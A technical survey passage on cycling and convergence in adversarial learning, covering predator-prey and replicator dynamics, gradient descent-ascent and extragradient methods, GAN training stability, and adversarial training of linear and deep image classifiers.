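As with foxes and rabbits, every loop has the same averages, here ½ for both x and y, and the same argument proves it. Over a long period the filter guards against each trick half the time. But at some points on the larger loop it guards against A nine times out of ten, and a spammer who switched to B then would nearly always get through. The average would protect users only if the filter's operators kept all its past versions and picked one at random for each message.

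### How close this is to Lotka-Volterra

In 1981 Josef Hofbauer showed that the replicator and Lotka-Volterra equations are equivalent, up to a change of variables and of time. *Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics* (2025) quotes the general theorem from a textbook by Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund. The theorem matches a replicator equation for n strategies with a Lotka-Volterra equation for n − 1 species. These Lotka-Volterra equations are more general than the classical predator-prey pair, because any species can help or harm any other and also affect its own growth.

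*Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) gives a short version of the proof. It divides the share of each strategy by u, the share of the last one. By the quotient rule, each ratio grows at a rate equal to the difference between the two strategies' payoffs. Each payoff is a sum of the shares with fixed weights, so this difference equals u times an expression that contains only the ratios. Without the factor u, the equations for the ratios are Lotka-Volterra equations. The factor multiplies every rate of change equally, so it changes the system's speed along its path but not the path itself.

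Pistone and Rogantin (2015), in *The gradient flow of the polarization measure. With an appendix*, do the conversion in the opposite direction. They divide prey and predator numbers by their equilibrium levels, add a third type whose number is always 1, and turn the three numbers into shares, which follow a replicator equation. In the running example, the coexistence point of 25 prey and 10 predators becomes an equal three-way split.

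This game takes place inside one population with three types, whereas matching pennies has two players with two options each. Hofbauer's theorem therefore doesn't turn matching pennies into the classical predator-prey equations, but a direct calculation comes close. Write the spammer's odds of using A as p = x/(1 − x), and the filter's odds of guarding against it as q = y/(1 − y). Then

p′ = 2p(1 − q)/(1 + q)

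q′ = 2q(p − 1)/(1 + p)

The classical predator-prey equations with all four constants equal to 1 are p′ = p(1 − q) and q′ = q(p − 1). At equilibrium both odds are 1, so close to it both denominators are about 2 and the two systems agree. Farther from equilibrium, the denominators change the shape and timing of the loops, but the loops stay closed. The predator-prey form follows here from the way the players learn, whereas the papers on worms and botnets assumed it by analogy.

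### Why play keeps returning

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that a large family of learning rules, called follow-the-regularized-leader, behaves in a large family of games much as the replicator dynamics do in matching pennies. Each player keeps a running score for every option, which is the total payoff that the option would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mix of options with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty, called the regularizer, for concentrating on too few options. Without the penalty, the player would jump to a different option whenever the lead changed. With a penalty based on entropy, the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its score, and the probabilities follow the replicator dynamics. A penalty based on squared probabilities gives a different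 rule from the same family.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their options, almost every path comes back as close as one likes to its starting point, infinitely often. Mathematicians call this Poincaré recurrence. Their proof combines the preservation of volume with a conserved quantity.

Volume here is measured in a space whose coordinates are differences between scores. In matching pennies, these are the spammer's lead of trick A over trick B and the filter's lead of guarding against A over guarding against B. The spammer's lead changes at a rate that depends only on what the filter is doing, and vice versa. Suppose the spammer's lead is plotted horizontally and the filter's vertically, with a small square of starting points. All the points in one row have the same filter strategy, so they move sideways at the same speed.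 Likewise, all the points in one column have the same spammer strategy, so they move up or down at the same speed. The square shears and bends, but its area stays the same. Play therefore can't converge from every nearby starting point, because the square would have to shrink to a point.

The conserved quantity prevents the square from drifting to infinity. For the replicator dynamics in matching pennies it is −½ ln H, which is the earlier quantity in another form. It also stays constant in other zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, because every option earns the same against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, and this makes the two players' contributions cancel.

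A patch of fixed area thus moves around inside a bounded region. If its positions at regular intervals never overlapped, their total area would eventually exceed that of the region. So two positions must overlap, and running time backwards from that overlap shows that a later position of the patch overlaps with the first. Recurrence is weaker than a cycle because in larger games this return can take extremely long and need not be regular, so a short record of such a contest might contain no repetition.

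The theorem holds even if the two players use different regularizers. It also covers networks of players who compete in pairs, as long as an equilibrium exists in which every player uses all its options.

Without such an equilibrium, the previously conserved quantity falls at first. The players gradually stop using options that belong to no equilibrium, and play then circles among the rest. For example, if the spammer had a third trick that the filter always stopped, the spammer would drop it and keep switching between A and B.

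According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. This condition is slightly too strict, because a defence that beats every available attack also ends the cycle. If the filter has a third option that stops both tricks with no added drawback, it uses the single-trick defences less and less often. The spammer's mix then stops changing because both tricks fail equally often. The spammer could stop at any mix, so the game has many equilibria, but play still converges.

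The learning rules do come with a guarantee about average strategies. A player's regret is how much more it could have gained per round by playing the best single option throughout. Under follow-the-regularized-leader in continuous time, regret is at most a constant divided by the time elapsed. If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies must be close to an equilibrium. But Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that systems that settle and systems that cycle can have equally low regret. Low regret is therefore not evidence that the players' current strategies have stopped changing.

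The guarantee about averages also depends on the payoffs staying fixed. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) varied the payoffs periodically while keeping the equilibrium the same. Play was still recurrent, but the average strategies could fail to converge to the equilibrium even in very simple games. This matters for contests such as spam, where the value of an attack may well depend on the time of year.

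### Learning in steps

The equations so far describe smooth motion, but a computer updates parameters in steps. The usual method is gradient descent, which moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In a zero-sum game, one player descends a function while the other ascends it, so the method is called gradient descent-ascent.

The simplest example is f = xy, where x and y can now be any numbers rather than probabilities. One player changes x to make f smaller, and the other changes y to make it larger. The equilibrium is at (0, 0). The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both players follow the slope continuously, x′ = −y and y′ = x. The point (x, y) then moves in a circle around the equilibrium, because x² + y² stays constant.

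If both players now take steps of size s at the same time, the new x is x − sy and the new y is y + sx. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + s². With s = 0.1, the distance grows by half a per cent per step. After 100 steps, or about 1.6 turns, it is 1.64 times the original. The distance grows because each straight step overshoots the circle, as it did with Euler's method.

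If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new value of x, the path stays on an ellipse instead of spiralling outwards, because alternating steps conserve x² + y² − sxy.

The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, turns the circle into an inward spiral. Both players make a trial step, calculate the slopes at the trial point, and use those slopes to make the real step from where they started. From (1, 0) with s = 0.1, the trial step leads to (1, 0.1), where the slopes are 0.1 for x and 1 for y. The real step leads to (0.99, 0.1), which is closer to the equilibrium than the start. An ordinary step would have ended at the trial point, which is further from the equilibrium than the start. Each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − s² + s⁴, so 100 steps reduce the distance to 0.61 of its original value.

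Looking ahead works because the direction of travel turns as the players go round the circle. An ordinary step uses the direction at the current point, which is out of date by the end of the step. Each player therefore responds to where the opponent was, which widens the swing. The direction at the trial point has turned a little towards the centre, so each player starts to turn back before the opponent's move arrives. Gidel and colleagues describe the method as an easily computed approximation to an implicit step, which uses the slopes at the point where the step ends. Implicit steps converge in this game for any step size, but each one usually requires solving a difficult equation.

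The trial step doubles the number of slopes to calculate. *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) analyses the optimistic gradient method, which avoids this by using twice the current slope minus the previous one. This amounts to assuming that the slope will change again by as much as it just did. The method also converges on games like f = xy.

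| Method | Slope that each player follows | Distance after 100 steps of 0.1, starting from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Current slope | 1.64 |
| Alternating | Current slope, with the players taking turns | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | Slope at a trial point one step ahead | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | Twice the current slope minus the previous one | 0.61 |

Averaging helps only if play stays bounded. Gidel and colleagues prove that the average of the points converges to the equilibrium when the players alternate steps, but diverges when they move simultaneously. After 1,000 simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the players are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started, and the average of all their points is 1.4 times as far.

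The remedies can also cause divergence. *Training GANs with predictive projection centripetal acceleration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares several methods on f = 3x² + y² + 4xy. Plain gradient descent-ascent converged to (0, 0), while a predictive method similar to extragradient diverged. Its trial step of 1 was too long for this function, and calculation shows that the method would have converged with a trial step of 0.1.

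In the same example, plain gradient play converged to a point that is not an equilibrium. With x at 0, f is y², so the player who wants f to be large would gain by moving y away from 0 in either direction. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that this can happen with both the plain and the optimistic method, and that the optimistic method can settle at some points that the plain method avoids. So even when two learners stop moving, one of them may still have a better strategy nearby.

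### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. The generator plays a similar role to an attacker trying to evade a detector, although people who train GANs usually want the images rather than the detector. Researchers have studied convergence in GANs more closely than in almost any other pair of competing networks.

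Much of that work uses a model called the Dirac-GAN, which has only two parameters, θ and ψ. All the real data are the number 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator scores a number by multiplying it by ψ. At equilibrium both parameters are 0. Near that point the game is again f = xy, up to sign and a constant factor. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) used this model in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* to show that ordinary GAN training and some popular variants do not always converge, even when they start near the equilibrium.

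Adding random noise to the data did produce convergence, as did penalising the discriminator for having a steep slope at the data points. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains why the penalty works. Once the generated data match the real data, a discriminator that still slopes pushes the generator away from that solution, and the generator oscillates around it. In the simple game, such a penalty changes f to xy − ½cy², where c is the penalty's strength. Smooth play then spirals inwards, and with c = 0.2 each turn is about half as wide as the last. When both players take simultaneous steps, play spirals inwards only if c is larger than s, because the penalty must also outweigh the widening that the steps cause. The ceiling on prey numbers had a similar effect in the ecological model.

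In real networks, unlike in f = xy, parameters affect the output nonlinearly. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied this using "hidden" games. In hidden matching pennies, each player adjusts parameters, a nonlinear function turns them into a probability, and together the probabilities set each player's chance of winning. If each player has one parameter and the function is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), the equations match the replicator dynamics, except that x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are squared. Play still circles the equilibrium, but the conserved quantity is different. With more than two options, play becomes recurrent, as in the theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues.

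Flokas and colleagues also found that play can stop where the nonlinear function is flat, because the gradient there is zero even though the underlying game is not at equilibrium. This could explain why the botnet detector's reward stayed at 0.4, but nobody has tested this. Time averages still recover the equilibrium in some hidden games, but the average has to be over the players' behaviour. Averaging the parameters of saved networks would produce a new network that might behave unlike any of them.

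*Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports that one small GAN diverged, cycled or converged depending on how it was updated. The GAN was trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs. Its discriminator had a single layer, and its generator could only shift random noise by a fixed amount in each pixel. All runs started from the same point near a solution, with a step size of 0.2 and batches of ten images. As with f = xy, simultaneous steps spiralled outwards, alternating steps fell into a stable cycle, and the extragradient method converged.

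They then added a penalty on the size of both networks' parameters and repeated the run with simultaneous steps. As they increased the penalty, the networks went from diverging to following a limit cycle, which shrank to a point somewhere between strengths of 0.4 and 0.6. In a version with only two parameters, the cycle disappeared at a strength of about 0.269. This change is a Hopf bifurcation, in which the real part of a pair of complex eigenvalues changes sign and a cycle appears or disappears around the equilibrium. The same thing happens in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model when the prey's food supply crosses its threshold.

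The result probably overstates how well the penalty works. The penalty pulls all parameters towards zero, which in this GAN was very nearly the solution. In larger networks the solution lies elsewhere, so a strong enough penalty might end the cycle by keeping both networks from reaching it.

Grimmer and colleagues also constructed games in which convergence depends on where play starts. In one, simultaneous steps converge if play starts close to the equilibrium, but a repelling cycle surrounds this region, and play that starts outside the cycle never reaches the equilibrium. In another, even the extragradient method ends up in a limit cycle unless the players affect each other strongly enough. Proofs of convergence near an equilibrium, including those for gradient penalties, do not rule out such cases.

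The remedies have measurably improved larger GANs. Gidel and colleagues applied averaging and extragradient-style steps to a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and improved two standard measures of image quality by 4 to 6 per cent over an earlier method. In *Controlled-Minimax*, the most recent proposal, Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026) report bigger improvements. They borrow from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps machines from oscillating. They add a damping term, meant to act like friction on both networks, and a coupling term, which adds a small multiple of each network's slope to the other's update.

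On the Dirac-GAN, the standard method circled indefinitely and Controlled-Minimax spiralled into the equilibrium. Luo and colleagues then tested it on StyleGAN2-ada, an image generator, with three sets of images. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. The range is how much the score moved on the last of seven days of training.

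| Images | Standard training: score (range) | Best Controlled-Minimax setting: score (range) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.37 (0.24) | 2.91 (0.02) |
| LSUN Cat | 10.48 (0.44) | 8.18 (0.16) |
| FFHQ (faces) | 7.81 (0.39) | 5.46 (0.16) |

Nine settings on each of three collections gave 27 results, and 25 of them were better than standard training. So the gains don't come merely from picking the best of many runs.

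It is less clear that they come from suppressing a cycle. The theorem behind the method covers smooth motion near an equilibrium, and it guarantees only that the parameters slow to a halt, which could happen away from the equilibrium. Luo and colleagues leave stability in discrete steps to future work. This matters on f = xy, where the damping term in their published update rule only shortens the steps and a positive coupling term pushes the players away from the equilibrium. On f = −xy, which is the same contest with the sign of one player's number reversed, positive coupling pulls them towards it, and the Dirac-GAN happens to be of this kind. In a large network, the method pairs the parameters of the generator and the discriminator in the order they are listed, so nothing ensures that the coupling has the right sign.

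The effect is also puzzlingly large. With the weakest damping and coupling, the rule should change each update by only about a tenth of a per cent, unless the two networks' slopes differ greatly in size. Yet the score on faces improved from 7.81 to 6.06. The steadier scores are a real result, but linking them to the end of a cycle would require a test that tracked the networks' parameters.

### When two learners circle

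The smooth cycles in these games depend on both sides keeping some state from one round to the next, such as a running score or a set of parameters. Suppose instead that the attacker in f = xy keeps no state and works out the best attack from scratch before each of the defender's steps. If y must lie between −1 and 1, the attacker chooses 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so the defender's loss is the absolute value of x. The attack always responds to the current x, which removes the lag that would produce a cycle. Starting from x = 1, a defender taking steps of 0.1 reaches 0 in ten steps and then stays within 0.1 of it.

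The conserved quantities and neutral cycles in this section also require both sides to move gradually. Players who alternate between best responses can cycle too, but they do so in jumps, so these results no longer apply.

Finally, cycling requires a mixed equilibrium, in which each side's best choice changes with the other's. A filter that stopped both tricks at once would remove the spammer's reason to switch. Even when all these conditions hold, a penalty or a look-ahead step can damp the cycle. People who train an attacker and a defender together can choose the learning rules and make the attacker start afresh each time, but they have much less control over whether a single defence can stop every attack.

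## A linear classifier whose adversarial training never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a game in which each side switches straight to its best response instead of learning gradually. They proved that adversarial training can then go on changing the classifier for ever, even when it is linear, one of the simplest kinds of model in machine learning. The game has an equilibrium with a robust classifier, but training overshoots it in every round.

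### Features that an attacker can reverse

A linear classifier multiplies each feature, or measured property, of an input by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Balcan and colleagues assume that each feature has a mean of μ among examples labelled +1 and −μ among examples labelled −1, and that features vary independently within each label. The attacker can change every feature of every example by up to ε. A feature is robust if μ, ignoring its sign, is larger than ε, and non-robust otherwise. The attacker can usually push a non-robust feature's two means past each other, so that the feature points to the wrong label.

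In each round, the attacker finds the worst attack on the current classifier. The defender then trains a new classifier on the attacked data alone, choosing the weights that minimise the average loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The loss on an example is max(0, 1 − ys), where y is the label and s is the classifier's total, so it is zero once the total is on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

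The worst attack on a linear classifier is easy to find because it depends on the sign of each weight, not its size. If a weight is positive, the attacker subtracts ε from the matching feature in examples labelled +1 and adds ε in examples labelled −1. If the weight is negative, the attacker does the opposite.

Take a feature with a mean of 0.01, a budget of 0.02 and a positive weight at the start:

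| Round | Shift for examples labelled +1 | Mean after the attack | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | +0.02 | 0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |

The mean goes to 0.03 in the second round, rather than back to 0.01, because the attacker always starts from the original data. The feature now predicts the label better than it did in the clean data. This hurts the old classifier, which used the feature backwards, but the new one can make use of the stronger feature.

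### Why the proof needs many weak features

A weight on a non-robust feature cannot keep the same sign for two rounds, but it could become zero. To prove that training does not converge, Balcan and colleagues therefore had to show that the classifier goes on relying on such features. They considered data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise, and many non-robust ones. Training fails to converge if

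p < 1 − ½(σ/m + λ/(2m²)) − ½σ√(2/λ).

Here m is the square root of the sum of the squared means of the non-robust features, and σ, which is at least 1, is an upper limit on the standard deviation of any feature. This simplified version also requires ε to be more than twice each non-robust mean, so that a full shift never makes a feature less informative.

Adding non-robust features increases m, which shrinks the bracket. The last term shrinks only if λ is large, because a strong penalty keeps the weights small, which limits the noise in the total. When the condition holds, the non-robust features keep a minimum share of the squared weights, and the weight vector cannot shrink to zero. Each flip then moves the classifier by at least a fixed distance.

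In the synthetic experiment, the defender keeps relying on the non-robust features because together they predict better than the robust one. The robust feature is right 70 per cent of the time. Each of the 2,000 non-robust features has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right 84 per cent of the time on its own, and the sum of all 2,000 is practically never wrong. A non-robust feature is one that an attacker can reverse, but it can still predict well on clean data. A defender who fits only the latest attacked data will use these features whichever way they point. If there were only one non-robust feature, its weight would still flip, but few predictions would change.

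The theorem doesn't cover the experiment, because with p = 0.7 and these features, no value of λ satisfies even the more precise condition in the paper's appendix. Exact best responses must still eventually repeat, because the attack depends only on the signs of the weights, the next classifier depends only on the attack, and there are finitely many sign patterns. In the synthetic data, every non-robust feature keeps a non-zero weight, so all their signs flip every round and the cycle lasts exactly two rounds.

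### An equilibrium with a weaker attack

At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts robust features by the full budget but shifts each non-robust feature only by its mean. The feature with mean 0.01 then averages zero for both labels, so the defender's best weight for it is zero. With that weight at zero, the attacker can't affect the loss by changing the feature, so neither side gains by changing strategy.

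The attacker thus uses only half its budget on this feature, because a full shift would make the feature informative again, in the opposite direction. Spammers face a similar problem with a word that is slightly more common in genuine mail. If they put it in every message, the filter can treat it as a sign of spam. The word stops being informative only if they use it about as often as everybody else.

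The equilibrium classifier is also unique. Suppose there were two equilibria, one with classifier u and attack α, the other with classifier v and attack β, and write L(α, u) for the loss of u under α. Then

L(α, u) ≤ L(α, v) ≤ L(β, v) ≤ L(β, u) ≤ L(α, u).

The first and third steps hold because each classifier is the best against its own attack, and the second and fourth hold because each attack is the worst for its own classifier. The chain begins and ends with the same loss, so all the losses in it are equal, and u and v therefore have the same loss against α. But the penalty on squared weights means only one classifier can be best against any given attack, so u = v. Every equilibrium therefore gives non-robust features zero weight.

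### Putting the attack into the loss

The defender can find this classifier by allowing for the attacker's response in advance. The worst attack moves each example's total in the wrong direction by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The defender can therefore minimise the average of max(0, 1 − ys + ε‖w‖₁) plus the usual penalty, with no separate attacker. When ε is 0.02, a unit of weight on a feature with mean 0.01 improves the average total by at most 0.01 but lets the attacker worsen it by 0.02, so the best weight is zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that this direct method ignores non-robust features throughout this family of games.

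Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, because the defender commits first and the attacker responds. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists in a related game. Its proof that a Nash equilibrium exists also requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which is generally false for neural networks.

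In the synthetic experiment, Balcan and colleagues trained classifiers for 50 rounds on 10,000 examples. Alternating training produced 100 per cent accuracy on clean data but 0 per cent robust accuracy. The direct method achieved 70 per cent on both, matching the success rate of the one robust feature.

The classifier gets every clean example right even though its weights keep flipping, probably because they had mixed signs. Suppose the attacker has just shifted 1,000 of the non-robust features to a mean of 0.03 and the other 1,000 to −0.01. The best weights are proportional to those means, say 3c and −c. On clean data, the features add an average of 30c − 10c = 20c to the total for the correct class, which is enough to classify practically every example correctly. But an attacker can subtract 0.02 × (3,000c + 1,000c) = 80c. If all the weights had started with the same sign, exact best responses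 would have made clean accuracy alternate between about 0 and 100 per cent.

Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell 0 from 1 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attacker could change each pixel by about a quarter of its range, and the defender took five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20 per cent with alternating training and 80 per cent with the direct method. When the attacker could change each pixel by three-eighths of its range, the figures were 0 and about 50 per cent. At half the range, where an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey, accuracy fell to 0 with both methods. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because neighbouring pixels are not independent. Even so, the classifier's weights still changed almost three times as much between rounds with alternating training as with the direct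 method.

The gap between the two methods almost vanished when the defender took only one gradient step per round. A second step lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by 10 percentage points, and a third brought the drop to almost 20. The similarity at one step follows from the mathematics, though Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. Just after the attacker calculates an attack, the gradient of the loss with that attack held fixed equals the gradient of the direct loss, so the first step is the same in both methods. Only later steps use an out-of-date attack.

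The theorem therefore describes a defender who trains for a long time against a fixed attack. Adversarial training of deep networks usually generates a new attack at every step. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks systematically drop non-robust features, although *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) suggests that they can still falsely memorise some.

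Computing a fresh attack at every step does not remove every oscillation. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed the direct method for a linear classifier with a slightly different loss and no penalty on the weights. They proved that if some linear classifier can withstand every permitted attack, then for any fixed step size the proportions between the weights converge to those of the most robust one. On some data, however, the loss rises infinitely often along the way. Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones, and it needs 1.6 billion weak ones for the loss to remain high after 100 steps. The weak features' weights keep crossing zero back and forth, as the defender did in the game f = xy against a fresh attack at every step. These steps become negligible relative to the strong feature's weight, unlike the flips in alternating training,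 which never fade.

### How the flips differ from a predator-prey orbit

Foxes and rabbits overshoot their equilibrium because their numbers take time to grow and shrink. In alternating training, each side moves straight to its best response with no gradual build-up, and the defender's response is out of date as soon as the attacker moves again. The cycle in the synthetic data lasts only two rounds, which is too short to show a quarter-cycle lag.

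The data, the budget and the penalty determine the size of the flips. A disturbance that changes the weights but not their signs disappears in the next round, whereas on a neutral cycle it would last for ever. A disturbance that reverses a weight's sign leaves that feature's flips permanently out of step with the others.

Predator and prey numbers average to their coexistence point, but a weight that alternates between 3c and −c averages c instead of the equilibrium value of zero. Averaging the saved classifiers would therefore not help. The resulting classifier would have weight c on all 2,000 features, and its robust accuracy would still be 0 because the attacker can subtract 40c from a total of about 20c.

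The endless flipping also depends on the defender throwing away old attacks. If the defender trained on all past attacks together, their shifts could cancel out. For example, a mixture with three examples shifted to −0.01 for every one shifted to 0.03 has a mean of zero. Each new attack would also change the mixture less than the one before, and standard results on online learning imply that the classifier's average distance from the equilibrium would shrink towards zero.

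In a cross-generation test, each attack from this training would beat every second classifier, past and future, and fail against the others. This is an extreme case of strategy cycling, because every beaten attack works again one round later.

### Whether an equilibrium exists at all

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a game between a deterministic classifier and an attacker has no pure equilibrium, which seems to contradict the existence result. But their attacker incurs a small penalty for changing examples, based on either how many it moves or how far it moves them, so it moves an example only if it can push it across the classifier's boundary. The attack pushes correctly classified examples near the boundary across it. The defender then gains by reversing its answers in the strip they left, which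 in turn changes the best attack.

Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can exist if the attacker isn't penalised for changing examples. With two overlapping bell curves, the attacker moves every example as far as allowed towards the boundary, and the defender's best boundary stays where it was. They call this equilibrium trivial and the attacker unrealistic. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) proved that a pure equilibrium always exists if there are two labels, changes carry no penalty and the defender can draw any boundary.

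Balcan and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker faces no penalty for making changes, and their equilibrium depends on this assumption. At that equilibrium, the attacker shifts non-robust features to which the defender gives no weight. If larger changes carried even a slightly larger penalty, the attacker would stop shifting those features, their means would return to 0.01, and the defender would start using them again. Real attackers often do face such a penalty, since a spammer who alters a message too much loses the sale. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) does not mention the penalty when it cites Pinot and colleagues for the claim that the deterministic game does not always have a pure equilibrium.

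*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides randomise and proves that approximate equilibria then always exist under mild conditions on the loss. In its example, half the examples have the label −1 and sit at position 0. The rest have the label +1 and are split equally between positions −1 and 1. The attacker can move any example by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −½, and another only to the right of ½. An attacker who knows which one is in use can make it misclassify every example. If the defender chooses between them at random, the error rate falls to three-quarters, because the attacker has to guess which way to move the examples at 0. As in matching pennies, the attacker should then choose at random too.

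The defender needs randomness in this example only because it is limited to two classifiers. A classifier that always answered −1 would be wrong just half the time, and no classifier could do better, because the attacker can move every example to 0. This is therefore a pure equilibrium of the kind that Pydi and Jog's theorem guarantees.

With three labels, a free choice of boundary may not be enough. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example where the attacker can move inputs with all three labels to the same point. The only robust answer there is to give each label a probability of one third, because any other answer would let the attacker gain by changing the attack.

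## Image classifiers trained against gradient attacks

A deep image classifier is usually trained against a new attack at every step, unlike the defender in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues. The standard procedure comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It doesn't produce the orbits of two-player learning, but the network can still lose robustness, either suddenly or gradually.

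### The min-max objective

Write θ for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker may add a change δ to the image, as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. Mądry and colleagues look for the parameters that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

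The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the permitted version of each image that gives the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer problem by choosing parameters that keep the loss low on those versions.

For a linear classifier, the signs of the weights give the worst attack immediately. A deep network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the attack by projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at a random point within the permitted range around the image. It calculates how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Any pixel that has left its permitted range goes back to the nearest edge, which is the "projection". The attack then repeats these steps from the new image:

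new image = clip(old image + α × sign of the gradient).

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 and trained against a seven-step attack that changes pixel values by 2 at each step. A pixel with the value 100 may therefore vary from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 95 and the gradient stays positive, it reaches 107 after six steps. The seventh would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the next step moves the value in the opposite direction, which is impossible in a one-step attack.

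PGD could in principle miss images with much higher loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at clearly different images, but the losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that follows gradients would find much higher losses.

After each attack, the defender takes one gradient step on the attacked batch. The training loss fell steadily, with sharp drops when Mądry and colleagues reduced the step size. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly, 50.0 per cent under the seven-step attack and 45.8 per cent under a twenty-step one. On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy was 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack they tried. Convergence alone does not show that a defence is good, because very small networks also converged, but to giving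 every image the same label, although they could learn to classify clean images.

### Danskin's theorem and the objection to it

The defender's step treats the attacked images as fixed data, but changing θ also changes the worst attack, so the step might not reduce the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues justify the step with a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. Let f(θ) be the maximum of Φ(θ, δ) over δ. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the slope of f in any direction is the largest slope of Φ in that direction among the δ that attain the maximum. If only one δ attains it, the gradient of f equals the gradient of Φ with respect to θ at that δ, and the defender can ignore the attacker's response when taking a small step.

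Real networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem's conditions do not hold exactly. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems. But they also drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that the gradient at any worst-case point gives a direction in which f falls, even when several points tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false, because a step in that direction can fail to lower f, however small the step.

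Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a counterexample from the earlier product game, where Φ = θδ and δ is between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of 0, so the attack could return any of them. If it returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and a step of size s moves the defender to θ = −s, where the worst-case loss is s.

In this example the defender was already at the minimum, so no step could have helped. Adding a second parameter, φ, shows that the same problem can occur even when a helpful step exists. Let Φ = θδ + 0.1φ. At θ = 0, the defender could reduce the worst-case loss by lowering φ alone. But with δ = 1 the gradient is (1, 0.1), so a step of size s changes the worst-case loss by s − 0.01s, a rise of 0.99s. The step reduces the loss at δ = 1 but increases it at δ = −1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial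 Robustness* (2024) describes the same risk for text classifiers, where a step that fixes one adversarial example may make others worse.

The next attack in this example is δ = −1, which returns θ to 0. After the two steps, φ has fallen by 0.2s and the worst-case loss is 0.02s lower than at the start. Every other step therefore raises the worst-case loss, but training still makes progress, with a jitter no larger than one step. This may partly explain why the flawed argument has done so little damage in practice.

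Ties, or at least near-ties, seem common in real networks. Cevher reports that attacks on the same image from different starting points find clearly different changes with similarly high losses, much as Mądry and colleagues had found. Latorre and colleagues therefore designed a method to find a step that works against several worst cases at once. On CIFAR-10, it was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster early on. But PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both standard components. Latorre and colleagues say they can't explain why with current theory.

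An attack that misses the maximum loss may be a bigger problem than a tie for the maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that such an attack can give the defender a useless update direction, or none at all.

### An attacker with no memory

PGD training discards each attack after the network trains on it. When the same image comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point. Only the network persists from one batch to the next, so the procedure resembles minimising one function, the worst-case loss, more than it resembles two interacting populations.

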